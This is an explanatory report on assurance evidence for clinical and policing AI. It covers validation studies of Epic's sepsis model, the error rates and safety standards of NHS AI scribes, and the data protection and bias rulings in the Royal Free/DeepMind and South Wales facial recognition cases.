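A sepsis alert is easier to check than a dose because the record later shows whether the patient developed sepsis. Epic Systems supplies record software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals installed its sepsis model. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

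Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. An external validation tests a model on patients from outside the data used to develop it. The study used the scores the software had calculated every 15 minutes during 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

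The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight to find one case. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the total with sepsis) whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

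Epic's results differed from the Michigan team's because the two sides had defined sepsis and its starting time differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated each case from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used definitions closer to those used by American public health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

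The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation, on 77,000 adults, that found the same problem. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after tests or treatment had begun, by which time doctors had little need for them.

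### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

Even with an agreed definition of sepsis and fair timing, an AUC applies only to the patients it was measured on. External tests of Epic's original model have produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to use another warning score outside the setting where it was developed. The patients, the inputs and the outcome all posed obstacles. Patients may be sicker or have more complicated illnesses than those in the development data. Inputs can differ because one hospital runs a blood test within the hour and another takes half a day, or because staff record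 the same measurement differently. The outcome changes whenever a hospital uses its own definition of sepsis.

A model can also become much less useful where sepsis is rarer, even if its accuracy stays the same, because its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) falls. For example, an alert that catches 60% of sepsis cases and doesn't fire for 90% of other patients will be correct less often in a hospital where fewer patients have sepsis.

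- A city teaching hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis. The alert catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so 60 of its 150 alerts are correct, or 40%.
- A small-town hospital also has 1,000 patients, but only 20 develop sepsis. The alert catches 12 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Now 12 of its 110 alerts are correct, or 11%.

Nurses in the small town would see about eight false alarms for every real one. They might reasonably start to ignore the alarms, and the model would then have even less effect than these figures suggest.

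### Epic's second version

The Michigan results are for the original version of Epic's software, which Epic replaced with version 2 in 2022. Version 2 combines many decision trees, whereas the original used a single weighted formula. Each hospital can train version 2 on data from its own past patients. The training uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition based on signs of infection and organ failure. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

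In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 of the model through 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems while the original ran unseen in the background. Version 2 performed better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, roughly double the original's share.

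The hospitals still differed widely. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so copying the other's threshold would have caused many more missed cases in Michigan and many more false alerts at Emory. MetroHealth in Ohio had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

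The 60% figure excludes some patients. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The model could therefore give a useful warning for about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients there, which is 60% of the remaining 70. That is still better than the 33% in the 2021 study, but the comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

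Testing is also harder when staff can see the alerts, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of how Sepsis-3 identifies a case, so the alert can make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed steady after the four systems switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. A silent test, in which the software scores live patients but shows staff nothing, avoids the problem.

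*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, before it decided whether to use version 2. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training; 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports; and 0.85 under a third definition, used for public health surveillance. With a threshold chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have had to examine about nine patients for each case found.

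The overall AUC makes the model look better than it is, because two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are easy to tell apart from very sick patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order caused no such drop. How much warning the model gives therefore depends partly on which action we count as the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

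### Whether alerts change treatment or deaths

None of these studies measured whether the model improved patient outcomes, and good warnings do not guarantee that it will. Festor and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an alert for acute kidney injury that found possible harm in some settings.

There is less evidence that sepsis software benefits patients than that it is accurate. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found that only three measured what happened in practice as well as accuracy. One of these, a trial at a single hospital in Thailand, randomly assigned groups of patients to the alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to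 attribute the difference to the alert. However, the purpose of faster antibiotics is to help patients survive, which these figures do not measure, and some patients who receive antibiotics turn out not to have needed them.

The best-known evidence on whether sepsis software reduces deaths concerns TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 staff at five sites used it over two years in more than 760,000 patient encounters, including over 17,000 with sepsis. The results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths.

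The study was large and took place in ordinary care, which makes it much more informative than another accuracy test. But its main comparison was between patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours and patients whose alert waited longer, and patients were not assigned to these groups at random. A well-staffed ward may do everything quickly, including confirming alerts. A patient whose illness is hard to diagnose may get a late confirmation and be more likely to die regardless of the delay. The researchers' adjustments could cover only the differences they had recorded. The study therefore supports an association between prompt use of the alert and survival, but does not establish how many deaths the software itself prevented.

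Two other programmes have reported lower mortality. *Digital Sepsis Alert*, from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, reports a 14% relative fall in hospital deaths among patients flagged by an alert in north-west London. It does not describe the alert as machine learning. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which Epic's general deterioration score automatically called an emergency team to the patient. Deaths were lower with the automatic calls. That score is a separate product from Epic's sepsis model, so a hospital cannot use the result as evidence for the sepsis model. The result does suggest that part of the benefit may come from what happens after an alert, which a study of accuracy alone would not detect.

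A randomised trial has to be very large to detect a reduction in deaths. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die, close to the rate at the four American health systems, and an alert could reduce that to 8%. A simple trial would need about 3,200 sepsis patients with the alert and 3,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of sepsis in the four-system study, the trial would have to include nearly 200,000 hospital encounters, and more if it randomised whole wards.

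### A ladder of evidence

A safety case can allow for these differences by matching each claim to the evidence behind it. The table is ordered from the weakest evidence of effectiveness to the strongest.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the developer's own past records | The model ranked those patients well | Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on another hospital's past records | The model would have ranked that hospital's patients about as well | Michigan in 2021, where the claim failed |
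| A silent test on live patients | The model can give timely warnings with this hospital's data and routines | Mass General Brigham |
| Treatment times in a randomised trial | Staff treat sepsis sooner because of the alert | The Thai trial |
| Deaths, compared without random assignment | Patients whose clinicians used the alert promptly survived more often | TREWS |
| Deaths in a randomised trial | The alert itself saves lives in hospitals like those in the trial | The kidney alert trial looked for a benefit of this kind and found possible harm |

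*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the evidence should become stronger as a system's actions become more immediate and harder to reverse. An alert that sends a nurse to look at a patient needs less evidence than a program that sets a vasopressor dose. The AI Clinician is still at the bottom of the ladder, and a silent test would help it less than it helps an alert, because if the doctor gives a different dose, nobody finds out what the recommended dose would have done. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective. It accepts using AI for decision support but calls for stronger evidence before any program acts unsupervised.

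A hospital needs to test sepsis software locally even when there is strong evidence from elsewhere. A trial in Thailand, for example, does not measure how quickly an Ohio hospital's laboratory returns blood counts. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) lists failure to check an algorithm's validity at the buyer's own site among the known safety problems of medical AI. The check can be short. Mass General Brigham's silent test lasted less than six months. But a hospital has to repeat the check when the model or the conditions around it change. Hospitals that train version 2 on their own patients end up with different models under the same product name, so a good result at one justifies testing the software at another, but not using it there without a test.

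## AI note-taking in the NHS: fitting software into clinical work

In England, a hospital that buys clinical software has to make its own safety case for using it, in addition to the manufacturer's safety case for the product. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, show why both are needed. Whether a wrong word in a draft harms a patient depends on the doctor who checks the draft, the system that stores it and everyone who later relies on the record.

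Scribes, which the NHS also calls ambient voice technology, turn speech into text and use a large language model to summarise it. Many also draft letters or fill in parts of the patient's record. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) estimates that they could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. An NHS England-sponsored study found that appointments became 8.2% shorter, according to NHS England's guide *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026). But in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (2026), an early report from a national evaluation, Shand and Morris say there is surprisingly little robust evidence on what scribes deliver.

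### Two linked safety cases

Two standards from 2009 set the safety rules. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it, such as hospitals and GP practices. Manufacturers and user organisations both need a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who oversees the safety work. Both also keep a hazard log and set out their safety case in a safety case report.

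NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, obliges them to provide documents good enough for the hospital to make its own informed risk assessment. The hospital can then combine the supplier's account of how it built and tested the scribe with its own knowledge of local conditions, such as a Tuesday clinic that always runs late or a record system that keeps allergies on a separate screen.

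The handover between supplier and hospital can go wrong. NHS England's hazard log template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a consultancy that teaches the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) that people interpret these terms in many different ways. For example, a supplier might rate a hazard as low because doctors check every note. If the hospital copies that rating as its starting point, then lowers it again because its doctors check every note, the same check is counted twice.

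NHS England is reviewing the standards but has not replaced them. The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and NHS England has promised to publish a response before it revises the standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* summarises what 11 focus groups of suppliers, health care providers and safety officers said in 2025. Participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory and knew of no other standard that could replace them, but they found gaps in how the standards cover AI, interactions between complex systems and monitoring after installation.

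NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance with the standards mandatory, but the review explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has strengthened the underlying law, which has provided for a duty to comply since July 2025 and has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England will probably use these powers when it issues new versions of the standards.

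### One missing allergy

A hypothetical example shows what each of the two safety cases covers. A woman tells a hospital doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell, but the AI scribe's draft note lists "no known drug allergies". The doctor is running late and reads the diagnosis and plan but skims the rest before approving the note. The software saves it to the woman's record. Four months later she has a chest infection, and another doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

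The first step in this story has happened in tests. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a note that recorded no allergies alongside a new prescription, although the doctor had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. They also found the reverse error, in which the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy after a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies. Such an error could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

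To find such hazards in advance, safety engineers go through a service step by step and ask how each step could deviate from what they intended. Despotou, Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, applied this method to an emergency department to show how a hospital could build its safety case. They combined each task with a guideword such as "wrong" or "omission", asked whether the result was plausible, traced its effects, and gave each control an owner. For the missing allergy, the result might look like this:

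| Step | What goes wrong | Supplier's controls (DCB0129) | Hospital's controls (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The microphone misses the patient's answer | Mark the speech as inaudible and leave the field blank | Test the scribe in noisy rooms and with local accents |
| Drafting | The scribe drops or reverses the allergy | Test allergy statements separately from overall accuracy | Compare a sample of notes with what patients said |
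| Checking | The doctor approves the note without noticing | Show the allergy beside the words it came from and ask for confirmation | Train staff and leave time for checking |
| Saving | The allergy reaches the note but not the allergy list | Build a reliable link to the record and flag conflicts | Test the link with the hospital's own record system |
| Prescribing | No allergy alert appears | Tell hospitals promptly about known faults | Ask patients about allergies again before prescribing |

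Some of these controls are stronger than others. A supplier could display a message telling doctors to check every note, but *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, describes warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction. The MHRA expects manufacturers to first address a risk through design or other protective measures. A screen that will not save the note until the doctor confirms the allergy is harder to ignore than a message, although a hurried doctor can still click through it.

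The controls also depend on each other. Despotou and colleagues describe three barriers against a wrong prescription: guidance for the prescriber, an electronic alert and a review by a second clinician. The mistake reaches the patient only if all three fail. But if the allergy list is wrong, an alert that relies on it won't fire, and the second clinician will probably consult the same list. One bad note can therefore disable two of the three barriers. A hospital that multiplied their separate failure rates would badly underestimate the risk.

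### How often scribes make mistakes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations included recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, American clinic visits and 40 scenarios written by the team. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. That model and one from another company then tried to refute each possible error, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 177 notes, or 31.3%. Among notes from the British GP recordings, the share was 43.4%. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld all 12. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medication.

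The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the team gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore cannot compare two suppliers' error rates unless both counted errors in the same way.

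Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study, by Palm and colleagues, that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. They also cite a study by Reddy and colleagues in which thirty blinded raters compared notes from eleven AI scribes with notes by eighteen people. The AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality. But *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey from August 2025, found that 55% of British GPs who use scribes rated the output as better than standard notes. A hospital that wants to claim its scribe is no worse than its doctors' typing should measure the errors in its doctors' notes before it installs the scribe.

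### What clinicians catch

NHS England relies on clinicians to correct the drafts, but there is little evidence of how many errors they catch, and Fox and colleagues did not measure this. The GP survey is closer to ordinary practice. Of the 141 scribe users among its 1,003 respondents, 45 (32%) said they saw errors often or always, and 20 (14%) reported errors with significant to critical implications. These figures do not include errors that the GPs missed.

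Some errors get through. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog. In one, a test had found "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told the opposite. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. It was often patients who spotted the mistakes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says the watchdog began its research after patients reported errors in their records. Such reports cannot give an error rate, but they show that a safety case needs evidence before it can rely on the claim that "a clinician reviews every note".

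Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can see an invented aspirin allergy on the screen, but can notice a missing penicillin allergy only by remembering the conversation. Doctors can find omissions when they look for them. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI drafts and reported accidental omissions in 18%. But doctors read more carefully when they are evaluating a product than when they have a full waiting room.

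In another supplier's study, by Bergman and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the program may have flagged trivial ones. The study deliberately used two methods of different sensitivity, so the difference between the rates does not measure how many errors clinicians miss.

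An invented example shows how much the doctors' check matters. Suppose patients mention a drug allergy in 20,000 of a hospital's consultations each year, and the scribe gets 1% of these wrong, producing 200 wrong drafts. If doctors catch 90% of them, 20 errors enter the records, but if they catch only half, 100 do. Suppose an update then halves the scribe's errors to 100, but doctors trust it more and their catch rate falls from 90% to 70%. The records now receive 30 errors instead of 20, even though the model has improved. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this excessive trust in a machine.

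### The rules for buying a scribe

Medical device law does not cover most of this risk. Under the MHRA's guidance, published on 29 July 2026, a product is not a medical device if its only purpose is to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to check. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses, or orders tests without a clinician's review. A scribe that only summarises also counts as a device if its manufacturer advertises it as guiding diagnosis.

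An AI scribe that omits a penicillin allergy from a note can therefore fall outside device regulation. The two NHS safety standards still apply, which makes the hospital's and supplier's safety cases more important. The guidance for hospitals is not entirely consistent. Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is meant to follow the MHRA, but one of its boxes still describes summarising with generative AI as likely to make a product a medical device.

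NHS England also keeps a national registry of scribe suppliers. It opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers and had 30 by 8 October, according to its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. The original entry terms, in *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, required registration as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. Under the current guidance, suppliers need MHRA registration only where it applies. They also need evidence of benefit in the NHS setting they propose to serve, and a current assessment under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's common checklist for digital products, which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use.

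Suppliers on the registry certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It does not endorse any of the products, and it leaves all assurance to the local organisation. The registry does give hospitals access to the suppliers' evidence, which was hard to find before. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a study of 121 AI scribes with data collected before the registry opened, concluded that clinicians might struggle to verify whether a product met NHS safety standards.

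NHS England's guidance tells a hospital adopting an AI scribe to appoint a clinical safety officer, obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report, and write its own DCB0160 safety case and data protection impact assessment. Staff must approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it, and the hospital should collect monitoring data separately from the manufacturer. A pilot may last up to four months but does not exempt the supplier from the rules. In May 2026 NHS England was still preparing example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes, so early buyers had to start without them.

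On 6 August 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an investigation into how AI scribes may harm hospital patients and who is accountable for their safety. It expects to report in summer 2027, according to *AVT* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

### Start with the whole system

Testing a scribe alone cannot show how well it will work when connected to other software. The products that Fox and colleagues tested had no access to patient records, and some invented a name, sex or date that a record might have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%, so the same model could do better in a hospital that connected it properly. NHS England tells hospitals to connect scribes to their record systems, partly because copying and pasting can introduce errors or put a note in the wrong patient's file. But a connection can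 also create new hazards, such as a scribe replacing a correct allergy entry with a wrong one. Fox and colleagues did not test what happens when the record and the conversation disagree.

How a hospital uses the saved time also matters. In a 2026 letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England and the MHRA said they expect scribes to help create capacity for extra appointments. If a clinic uses all the saved time to see more patients, doctors may have no more time to check notes than they once had to write them. The letter lists automation bias among the risks for hospitals to consider. The safety case should state how long a proper check takes, and the clinic's timetable should allow for it.

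A hospital may not know when an update has changed the scribe it tested. Fox and colleagues collected some notes in June 2026 and the rest in August, but could not get a version number for any of the three products. The letter advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model. It also predicts that future scribes will order medicines and tests. An error that now stays in the record until someone acts on it could then immediately result in a prescription.

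Nuclear engineers have reached similar conclusions. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends considering the entire system around an AI component before analysing the component's own hazards. Engineers who cannot be sure how the component will behave may still be able to show that the surrounding system tolerates its failures. Adelard also warns that operators may have to diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge, so designers need to help them judge how much to trust it.

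For a scribe, this means asking first how a patient could receive a drug she is allergic to, rather than how accurate the summaries are. Answering that question involves examining the silent alert and the rushed doctor, while an assessment that starts with accuracy may examine only the draft. The hospital still needs model tests to know how many wrong drafts its doctors will have to catch.

The agreement between medicine and nuclear power is encouraging but isn't strong evidence. Despotou and colleagues also began with the whole service, but they judged their framework only by their own experience of applying it. Adelard's report is expert advice, not a trial comparing methods. Both publications also have a background in British safety engineering. Tim Kelly of York, whose warnings about bad safety cases came up in the Nimrod inquiry, co-wrote the hospital framework.

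### American and Korean guides

Other countries guide hospitals in different ways. *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026) compares a voluntary guide from the Coalition for Health AI, a group of American hospitals, technology companies and federal agencies, with a South Korean government guideline. Seven evaluators, four in the United States and three in South Korea, scored each document from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions and then agreed on final scores. The Korean guideline scored higher on governance (5 against 3) and on operational maturity, meaning how far it had become established practice (4 against 2). The American guide scored higher on practical tools (4 against 3) and public availability (5 against 3).

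The scores measure documents and the arrangements behind them, not hospital safety. The maturity scale also favours governments, because national implementation earns 4 points even when uptake is uneven. England's two standards might score well on it because they have been in use for more than 15 years and thousands of clinical safety officers have been trained. But the NHS focus groups wanted better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for non-compliance.

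## Patient records and police cameras: data protection in an assurance case

A hospital that tests sepsis software on its patients, or compares an AI scribe's notes with recordings of consultations, needs a legal right to use the personal data involved. Wanting to make the software safe does not give the hospital that right, as a London hospital trust found in 2017.

### The Royal Free and Streams

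On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of the AI company DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial records identifying patients who had come for treatment in the previous five years.

The records were for Streams, a phone app for detecting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, explain on DeepMind's behalf that Streams reviewed test results automatically and alerted the right clinician, with information about the patient's previous conditions. Streams then used fixed rules rather than machine learning, although Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal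 Free* (2017) calls the app "AI-powered". The legal problem would have been the same for any software a hospital tested on real patients.

DeepMind developed the app with dummy data, but the Trust argued that safety testing needed real records, according to Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's Lens*. The argument is reasonable on engineering grounds, because dummy records rarely contain the missing values and duplicate entries that can stop an alert from firing.

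The Trust's legal argument was weaker. It relied on "implied consent for direct care", the principle that doctors and nurses treating a patient may share that patient's information without asking each time. In a letter, the National Data Guardian (2016), who advises the government on patient confidentiality, pointed out that Streams was not yet in use at the hospital and that only small-scale testing had taken place. A developer who uses a patient's blood result to test an unfinished app is not giving direct care, even though a nurse who reads the same result to treat the patient is.

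The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. One reason, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), was that the Trust had not adequately told patients it would use their data in the test. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) lists breaches of at least four of the Act's eight principles. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains that safety testing fell outside direct care and that the Trust had no other obvious legal condition to rely on. The law firm considers DeepMind's involvement largely a distraction, because most of the criticisms would have applied even if the Trust had built and tested the app itself.

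The ICO did not forbid hospitals from testing software with real records. Afterwards, it advised weighing the benefits against the loss of privacy and sorting out the law before starting, because "you need a legal basis for processing personal data". The Trust signed an undertaking to change its practices, including by establishing a proper legal basis for future work.

By then the Trust had replaced the 2015 agreement. A letter from its medical director, Stephen Powis (2016), lists new contracts dated 10 November 2016 and a privacy impact assessment dated 17 November. An assessment finished after the contracts can explain a decision but is unlikely to change it. Tim Kelly made the same complaint about "apologetic" safety cases.

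People continued to disagree about what counts as a breach of confidence. After an audit by the law firm Linklaters, the National Data Guardian (2018) objected to a standard based on clinicians' consciences and preferred the principle that patients should face "no surprises" about who has seen their information. That principle is easier to support with evidence, because a hospital can show patients its information leaflet, describe the planned test and ask whether the test surprises them.

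### A police force's impact assessment

European and UK law require a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. The assessment documents how the use may affect people. The Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) shows how even a fairly detailed assessment can fail.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software turned each face into a set of measurements and compared these with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score passed a threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether to act. Lowering the threshold misses fewer wanted people but produces more false alerts. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all belonging to people it had no interest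 in.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged the practice and lost in 2019. Haddon-Cave, who had written the Nimrod Review, was one of the two judges who ruled against him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three of five grounds, including one about the impact assessment.

The court rejected some of the criticisms of the assessment. The force had explained how the system worked, admitted that it meant to scan as many people as possible, and discussed the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But it had wrongly assumed that its use of the cameras satisfied Article 8. Its rules gave officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, which could include people "where intelligence is required", and the assessment therefore failed to deal with the resulting risks.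 The force had relied on clear legal limits that it had never written, much as the Nimrod safety case relied on a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have.

### Why the supplier's word was not enough

The ICO also argued that the impact assessment ignored racial and gender bias, but that criticism fell outside the ground of appeal. The court instead considered bias under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may lead to discrimination. They cannot delegate this duty and must keep fulfilling it after a policy starts.

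Police constable Dominic Edgell reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, and he saw no sign of racial bias. The court objected that he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert.

Simplified figures show why that matters. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 200 of them set off false alerts, 197 white and three from ethnic minorities. If 1,500 of the passers-by belonged to ethnic minorities, both groups had a false alert rate of 0.2%. If only 300 did, their rate was 1%, about five times the white rate. The alerts are the same in both cases, and the force could not tell such cases apart because it deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect people's privacy.

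The force also pointed out that an officer checked each match. The court answered that people also misidentify faces, and that the check did not show whether the force's software was biased.

That left the supplier's assurance. A manager at a subsidiary of NEC, which made the software, said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the details, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave expert evidence for Bridges, said he could not tell from this whether the software was biased.

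The judges found that the force had never tried to check, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. They did not find that it was. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not release the force from its own duty. The same reasoning applies to other buyers of AI. A supplier's description of its training data can support a claim of fairness, but error rates for each group are much better evidence. Before signing the contract, a buyer should secure the right to measure them.

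### Police testing and the law in late 2026

After the judgment, South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory test their facial recognition software (Science & Technology in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). The results depended on the threshold. At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the laboratory found significantly more false matches for Black people than for Asian or white people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A claim that such software is fair therefore needs to include the threshold and evidence that officers keep to it.

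The laboratory found much larger differences in a separate tool that searches custody photographs in the Police National Database. In some circumstances the tool's false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, a difference that a test recording only ethnicity or only sex would not have shown.

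Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep a facial recognition system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An assurance case for such a system should specify in advance the error rate at which a force would stop using it, and who has the authority to order that.

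The High Court has since accepted clearer rules for live cameras. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), two judges upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024. It limits live facial recognition to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment before each use. Officers had stopped one claimant, Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, so the human check did not protect him from the mistake.

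The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested because the claimants argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. They did not challenge its proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty, so the court did not decide whether the police had tested adequately for bias. Starkey (2026) reported on the day of the judgment, in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, that an appeal would follow.

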